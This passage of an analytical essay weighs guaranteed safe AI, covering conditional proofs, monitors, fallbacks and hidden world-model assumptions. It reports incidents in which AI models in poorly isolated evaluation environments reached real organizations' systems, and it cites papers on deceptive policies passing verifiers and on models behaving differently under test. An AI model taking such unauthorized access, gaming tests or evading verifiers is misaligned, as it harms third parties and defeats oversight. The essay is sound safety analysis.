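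The backup's guarantee is also conditional, and the system must switch to the backup in time. For example, the car that can only brake might be traveling at 9 km/h when it passes a child standing one meter from its path. Its proof at that speed assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 meters per second. If the child starts to run at 5 meters per second, she is in front of the car after 0.2 seconds, but the car needs 0.5 seconds to stop, even if the monitor detects the violation instantly. The car would have just enough time to stop if she started running from 2.5 meters away.

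So for some assumptions, reacting after they fail is too late. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a car's monitors should trigger the backup "predictively", which here means slowing down near any child who might run. But then the car no longer relies on the assumption about 2 meters per second, at least near children, and it travels more slowly as a result.

Ammann describes a design that builds the timing into the proof. A capable but hard-to-verify controller runs the system, and a simpler one stands by. The verifier checks only whether the next couple of steps leave the system in a state from which the simple controller can still make it safe. If they don't, the simple controller takes over immediately. This is attractive because it is much easier to prove something about two steps than about a whole run. But the verifier computes the recoverable states from a world model. If that model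 assumes children move no faster than 2 meters per second, the verifier will count the car at 9 km/h as recoverable.

Another proposal is to limit how long an approval lasts. At the end of a fixed period, the AI system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Shorter periods make each proof easier and leave the world model less time to go out of date. They do little by themselves about a model that is already wrong, because the verifier will repeat the same check and renew the approval if nobody has changed the model. The end of each period is useful mainly as an occasion for people to compare the model with what happened during that period.

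A fallback should also work safely alongside other systems' fallbacks. Suppose thousands of cars use the same world model, and a storm exposes them all to conditions outside that model in the same minute. If every fallback stops its car in the road, each may satisfy its own small specification while the stopped cars together block ambulances. A verifier that checks one car at a time would not detect this problem.

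### If there is a guarantee, why monitor?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks planning for run-time monitoring is an excellent idea. But in the comment where he dismissed sound over-approximations, he added that monitoring would be entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. He therefore sees the plan to monitor as inconsistent with claiming a guarantee.

Advocates reply that the guarantee is about a model, and that the monitor is meant to detect differences between the model and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model's assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and want several layers of protection in case one fails. Their logic is right, and Sokolsky and colleagues proposed the same combination of proof and monitor for ordinary software.

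We can also write down what a monitor adds. Let Gua_b be the backup's smaller specification, which the main specification implies, and let Ass_b be the backup's assumptions. Gua_b can then fail only if the main assumptions fail without a timely switch, or if the backup's own assumptions fail:

P(Gua_b fails) ≤ P(Ass fails and the switch is missing or late) + P(Ass_b fails)

Suppose Ass fails in 1% of runs, the monitor misses the failure or detects it late in a tenth of those, and Ass_b fails in 0.01% of runs. The bound is then 0.11% instead of 1%, but it covers only the smaller specification and depends on Ass_b failing rarely. A dirty camera could blind the main system, the monitor and the backup together, and the estimates may all omit a hidden assumption that the three share.

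Hatfield-Dodds's remark still counts to some extent against the word "guarantee" as most people understand it. A developer who could show that P(Ass fails) was negligible would have little use for a monitor, so her plan to install one suggests that she can't show it. A commenter under Ammann's post who works on guaranteed safe AI sees the approach as one imperfect layer among several, and concedes that the name is a misnomer if others agree. Both sides want the monitor, so they disagree about monitoring less than it sounds. They still disagree about how much confidence the proof deserves before the monitor has collected any data.

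### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic found that it had wrongly assumed for months that some of its test environments had no internet connection. Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic measures how well they can attack computer systems, partly in environments that an outside partner builds. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and its partner had left some of these environments connected, and models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

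| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An incident that Anthropic's first search later missed |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models have broken out of a test environment |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to review its own records and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
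| August | Anthropic finds the incident from January |

The April incident thus went unnoticed for about three months and the January incident for about seven. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew of the open connection. The two organizations that Anthropic had been able to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. The first search covered about 141,000 evaluation runs. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and reported no further cases of similar severity.

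The incidents show how long an assumption can stay false in an organization with good reason to care about it. They don't show that a proof failed, because nobody had proved anything about these evaluations. The assumption, "the environment is never connected to the internet", is a safety property, and network records would have shown a violation, so it was about as easy to monitor as an assumption can be. It was also explicit, since the models' instructions stated it as fact. But the evaluations ran and produced results whether or not it was true, so nothing prompted anyone to check until another company reported a problem.

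In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Evaluations by outside partners were the largest gap. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the runs continuously.

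Anthropic also asks partners to stop telling a model that it has no internet access and instead tell it that it must not access the internet. In synthesis terms, the old wording stated an assumption about the environment, while the new wording states a requirement on the system, which still applies if someone leaves the connection open.

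## Does the record of synthesis count against guaranteed safe AI?

Nobody had proved anything about Anthropic's test environments, so the incidents there can't tell us what a proof is worth when its assumptions are doubtful. Reactive synthesis is a better place to look, because it has produced many proofs and researchers have spent years examining the assumptions behind them. A critic of guaranteed safe AI could turn their findings into an argument from precedent:

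1. A guarantee about an AI system has the form Ass → Gua.
2. In reactive synthesis, designers often wrote defective assumptions, even for small and closed domains.
3. The proofs did not reveal the defects.
4. An AI system that acts in the open world has an environment that is harder to model.

The conclusion is that a proof about an AI system adds less assurance than it appears to.

The proof can add only so much, because it does nothing about harm that happens when Ass fails. Dickson gives an example in which most of the risk is of this kind. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that internal bugs would not cause a failure in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof assumed that the transistors worked, and it did not cover the physical process of landing. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have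 failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If every failure has a single cause, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%. That improvement is well worth having, but anyone who took "formally verified" to mean that a landing was almost certain would be badly wrong.

### Are all guarantees conditional?

Dickson reads the proposals as promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann replies that a verifier can also prove a bound on a probability, so the choice between certainty and mere estimates is a false one. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty, so that the strength of the guarantee depends on how reliable the model is. Their bound (1 − ε)^n is the simplest way to do this.

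Such a guarantee is still conditional, since it assumes that ε is no larger than the developers think. But when that assumption is wrong, the guarantee weakens more gradually than those in synthesis. For a run of 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.00001 gives a bound of 0.99. If the true ε is twice as large, the bound should have been 0.98, so the developers were off by only 0.01. By contrast, a synthesized arbiter that assumes two clients never make requests at the same time may do anything for the rest of the run if they do so once. Small modeling errors are therefore less dangerous for guarantees that allow for them than the precedent suggests. The precedent still applies when ε leaves out a whole class of errors.

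Specifications at Level 5, which have to hold in every possible world, look like a clearer exception. One example is that the DNA synthesizer's gatekeeper program releases only sequences in its stored copy of the list, whatever customers order. But "the machine never makes a harmful sequence" can't hold in every possible world, because in some worlds the machine makes sequences the gatekeeper didn't release. Level 5 guarantees therefore mostly cover a system's own outputs, and even those depend on a computer that executes the program correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that people have hacked formally verified systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware.

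The premise therefore holds for any guarantee about outcomes in the world. Ammann accepts it without reservation.

### Drafts, and assumptions nobody could check

The evidence that designers often wrote defective assumptions comes largely from research benchmarks, and many of the specifications in them are closer to drafts than to finished products. Specifications that companies have relied on for years presumably contain fewer mistakes, but we have no comparable counts for them.

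More importantly, the counts mostly cover defects in the formulas: assumptions that were redundant or unnecessary, or that the system could make false. Critics of guaranteed safe AI worry more about assumptions that are untrue or missing. A benchmark can't show how often that happens, because it includes the formulas but not the factory or robot they describe.

We have only individual cases of untrue and hidden assumptions, such as the Warsaw landing and the bugs around verified servers. These show that experts make such mistakes, but not how often. We know about Warsaw because something went wrong, and the many landings on which both shock absorbers compressed as expected didn't lead to accident reports.

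A critic can fairly reply that specialists often wrote these specifications, with only a few signals to handle, and that the first world models for AI systems will also be drafts. So I would keep a weaker premise, that formal defects are common in drafts and that nobody knows how often assumptions are untrue.

### How people found the defects

Synthesis tools did report success on specifications with bad assumptions. But we know about many of these defects only because other tools found them:

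| Defect | How people found it | Did they need the real system? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant or unnecessary assumptions | Programs that analyze formulas | No |
| A model that never set a multiplier's start signal | A vacuity check, after which researchers looked for the cause | No |
| A forklift controller that stopped forever | People watched the forklift, though a check for well-separation would also flag the specification | Not necessarily |
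| A network that can duplicate messages | Researchers duplicated one and watched the servers | Yes |
| An aircraft that had landed on one side only | An accident | Yes |

An advocate of guaranteed safe AI can read much of this record as a success. Researchers defined one kind of defect after another and wrote programs to detect them, and developers of AI guarantees can use those programs from the start. The proofs did not reveal the defects, but developers need not rely on proofs alone.

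However, the programs need formulas to work on, and a black-box simulator at Level 1 does not provide them. Some researchers, including Delgrange, therefore want AI systems to learn models that programs can check. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that explores an unfamiliar puzzle environment, works out its rules, and writes them in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean ensures that each proof follows from the learned rules, so if the environment contradicts a proved result, the mistake must be in a rule. The system can then trace the mistake and explore further.

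This is good evidence for the advocates' claim that explicit assumptions are easier to correct. But these environments have discrete actions and give immediate, observable feedback. The paper leaves richer hidden state, delayed feedback and random events for later work. The example of the customer who joins two harmless sequences in his own laboratory involves both hidden state and delayed feedback, so a system like this might never detect that its prediction was wrong.

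*Epistemic Traps* (2026) directly criticizes guaranteed safe AI. It argues that if an agent's whole class of world models is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. For example, an agent that underestimates the risk of detection may settle on a deceptive policy, which then counts as verified because it is optimal according to the agent's beliefs. This objection to Dalrymple and colleagues only partly succeeds, because they don't require the verifier to share the AI system's beliefs. A verifier with a separate and better model could reject the policy. The paper's more serious objection is that verifying one policy against one model does not show what a system that keeps learning will eventually do. Developers could require a new proof after every change, but each proof would depend on a model of situations the system has only just begun to reach.

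### Is the open world harder to model?

Dickson argues that biology is far from having the models he thinks a proof would need. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell made of two billion atoms, a minimal cell chosen to make the task easier. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a new virus can take years to appear. Measuring the starting conditions is also hard. A multi-year project at Google mapped about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods at best, and thinks most of the gravest AI threats are too complex to model.

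Omohundro answers that the gatekeeper he and Tegmark proposed needs no such model, and Ammann answers that correct bounds are enough. She also limits the approach to domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate. It is better suited to systems where the behavior of many people averages out than to those where one person's action can decide the outcome. A city's electricity demand is therefore a reasonable candidate, unlike a conversation with one patient.

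Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated the contact with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But Ammann notes that this approximation has no certified error bound. The robot is therefore evidence that simple models can be useful, but not yet that they can support a guarantee.

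Omohundro's most important reply is that engineers don't have to accept the world as they find it. Chip designers follow rules that keep circuits predictable, and he wants AI developers to design systems that they can prove safe. For the environment, this means building it so that the assumption Ass is true. A sealed machine that obeys only signed commands is much easier to model than a human body. This limits the precedent, because synthesis usually takes the environment as given.

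But the sealed part has to end somewhere. A commenter under Dickson's post describes a program with a complete proof of its own behavior, which sends a series of ordinary requests over the internet that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. Ruling this out would require describing every way the rest of the world can break. The commenter thinks it will eventually be realistic to prove that a program behaves as intended, but that proving it harms nothing else is entirely out of reach.

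In the same discussion, Omohundro argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary experience, and that engineering models have a firm basis in them. Another commenter replied that engineers use different approximations for optical fibers, friction and semiconductors, and often connect them to deeper theory through measurements. If so, the links that a Level 4 world model needs are mostly empirical, and nobody can prove them from the fundamental laws alone.

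Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because in many of the most worrying scenarios an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably, which requires predicting the world well. However, the AI system only needs to be right about one plan, while the verifier has to be right about every plan it approves. The AI system's predictions may also come from a neural network that nobody can audit.

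AI may also help people write better models, but Dickson expects little from this. He argues that an artificial general intelligence is roughly as good as a human expert, and that experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems. I don't find this convincing, because an AI system that matches one expert can run in thousands of copies. Those copies still can't replace the laboratory measurements that a model of a new virus needs. Ammann does not want AI systems to take over the modeling completely, because their mistakes or deliberate deceptions would then become assumptions of the proof.

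*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among the research programs on safety by design. It describes such models as still "challenging to construct", a description both sides could accept.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit that would remain even if every assumption were true. For any fixed formal verifier, some behavior complies with the policy but is too complex for the verifier to prove that it does. A gatekeeper that accepts only behavior proved to comply would therefore refuse some harmless requests. This makes it less useful but not less safe, and developers can reduce the number of refusals by asking AI systems for designs simple enough to verify.

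### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds sees a substantial difficulty in each of three gaps: between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. An ordinary proof about a program closes only the second. When advocates add a world model to close the third, he objects, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit".

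Moving a problem can be worthwhile. With a gatekeeper, a developer no longer has to show that an AI system with billions of parameters never orders anything dangerous. She has to show instead that a machine obeys a signal, that two lists match, and that reviewers chose the sequences well, all of which she can do without understanding the AI system. The gatekeeper also answers another objection from Hatfield-Dodds, that neural networks are much too large for verification tools, because its proof doesn't cover the network.

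In other cases the new problem is at least as hard. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a guarantee for an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model would have to describe human physiology and the external causes of disease. Checking that model would probably be harder than comparing the system's diagnoses with those of good doctors.

Making a guarantee depend on assumptions is worthwhile if the assumptions are easier to check than the original claim. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that they often will be, and point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They say that whether this is true elsewhere is an empirical question. Chess is a favorable example because people invented its rules and wrote them all down.

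The direct list of threats that Hatfield-Dodds prefers has the same weakness as a formal model, because someone who never thought of customers joining sequences would leave this threat out of both. But adding a threat to a list takes a minute, while adding it to a formal model may require new variables and a new proof.

In his 2025 comment under Ammann's post, he called the whole agenda vaporware and said he would love to see a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the proposal appeared. ARIA could settle part of this disagreement for software, because a separate team is supposed to attack the systems its grantees verify. If the attackers get in, we will also learn whether they violated a written assumption or an unstated one.

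### What proofs cover and tests miss, and the reverse

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI reply that every safety method depends on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough for some specification, then presumably no method can ensure that the specification is met.

They also have their own precedent in bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theoretical understanding of engineering later reduced this to less than 0.4% per decade. Calculations about bridges also depend on assumptions, for example about loads and materials, so conditional reasoning can be very valuable. But engineers had many collapses to learn from, and an AI system that optimizes against its world model may in effect search for gaps in the calculations, which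 a bridge doesn't do.

The claim that all methods need assumptions is true of tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that tests support predictions about a system only if the inputs it receives in use resemble the test inputs. That is a strong assumption for an AI system that can recognize a test and behave differently, or for one that will operate for years. In his 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple adds that a requirement to prove correctness in all cases is much harder for an AI system to game than a set of test cases.

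But a world model makes only the written assumptions explicit, and tests of the real system are also affected by the unwritten ones. A test driver on a wet road doesn't need a variable for water. If the car skids, she finds out. The two methods therefore have different blind spots:

| | Happens often | Happens rarely, or only when an adversary causes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model describes it** | Proofs and tests can both reveal it | Proofs can rule it out, but tests usually miss it |
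| **The model leaves it out** | Tests can reveal it | Both usually miss it |

Suppose the model leaves out something that visibly ruins some runs of the real system. A proof relative to the model won't reveal it, but testing might. If it ruins one run in 100, testers have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 300 independent runs, even if nobody had thought of it before. If it ruins one run in 100,000, the chance is only 0.3%.

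Suppose instead that one order in a trillion makes the gatekeeper's program release a sequence that isn't in its stored copy. No practical number of random tests will find that order, but an adversary who reads the program might. A proof that the program releases only sequences in that copy would rule out any such order.

In *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary*, an opinion piece for business leaders, Somani (2026) makes this case for proofs. He writes that tests show what happened in the cases someone tried, while formal methods show what can't happen within a defined boundary. His example is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent false debt notices to people on welfare even though officials had reviewed it and used it on hundreds of thousands of cases. But as he describes it, the flaw was an invalid assumption about how to average income over time. A verifier that took this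 assumption as given would have confirmed that the program calculated every debt correctly, so the example supports examining assumptions more than it supports proving programs correct.

Omohundro claims that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every vulnerability. This is a good argument for proofs where the model describes the vulnerability, but AI systems that capable will also look for what the model leaves out. Even if proofs are necessary against them, the argument doesn't show that proofs are sufficient, and it is another reason to worry about hidden assumptions.

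### What a guarantee should report

In other safety-critical industries, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe them, a developer has to specify all the assumptions behind the claim that a system is safe enough, and a regulator can challenge them. They want the same for AI. A list of formulas would not be enough for that. The defects in synthesis suggest that a credible guarantee should report at least:

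- What it covers and what it does not, in words that a regulator can compare with the formulas.
- Why anyone believes each assumption. If a designer added it because the proof failed without it, the report should mention this.
- How direct the evidence is. Wang and colleagues separate this from the level at which a study measures outcomes. Accurate predictions in a simulator are weaker evidence than safe operation in the place of use.
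- Whether all the assumptions can hold together, whether the proof needs each of them, and whether it still succeeds for a system that acts arbitrarily.
- Who or what could make each assumption false, including the AI system itself and the effects of its widespread use.
- How a failure would show, how soon, and what the system would do next.
- How likely the assumptions are to hold, over what period, and how the developer estimated this.
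- How people searched for hidden assumptions, and what they found.
- How a regulator can tell that the proof is about the system in front of her.

Dickson doubts that anyone can meet the last requirement without intensive and continuous inspections. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but she acknowledges that people would then also have to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware, which is one more assumption to report.

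*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper by researchers at the nonprofit LawZero, already discloses some of this. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, led the work. LawZero wants to build an AI system that predicts events but gets no reward in training for the consequences of its predictions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that training is extremely unlikely to make such a system dangerous "under clearly stated conditions". The paper has separate parts near the beginning on what it establishes, what it does not establish, and its key assumptions and their scope. It also discusses objections to its modeling assumptions, and matches several objections to the component of the argument they concern.

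For the gatekeeper of the DNA synthesizer, part of such a report could look like this. The probabilities are invented:

| Assumption | Reason to believe it | What could make it false | How a failure would show | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the machine makes only what the gatekeeper has released | Attempts to bypass the gatekeeper failed | A technician rewires the machine | Through an independent sensor, if there is one | 0.1% |
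| A2: the stored copy matches the approved list | Records of past updates | An update arrives late | At the next daily comparison | 1% |
| A3: no approved sequence is harmful | Judgment of expert reviewers | The reviewers make a mistake | Possibly only when people fall ill | 5% |
| Harm comes only from single sequences | None, until someone thought of it | A customer joins two sequences | Not in any signal from the gatekeeper or the machine | Unknown |

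The vendor could correctly advertise that the probability of making a harmful sequence is zero relative to the model. With these figures, the bound for the real machine is 6.1% a year, the sum of the chances that A1, A2 and A3 fail. Most of that comes from A3, so a regulator with limited time should focus on how reviewers approve sequences. The bound does not cover harm from a customer joining two sequences, because both can be harmless when they leave the machine.
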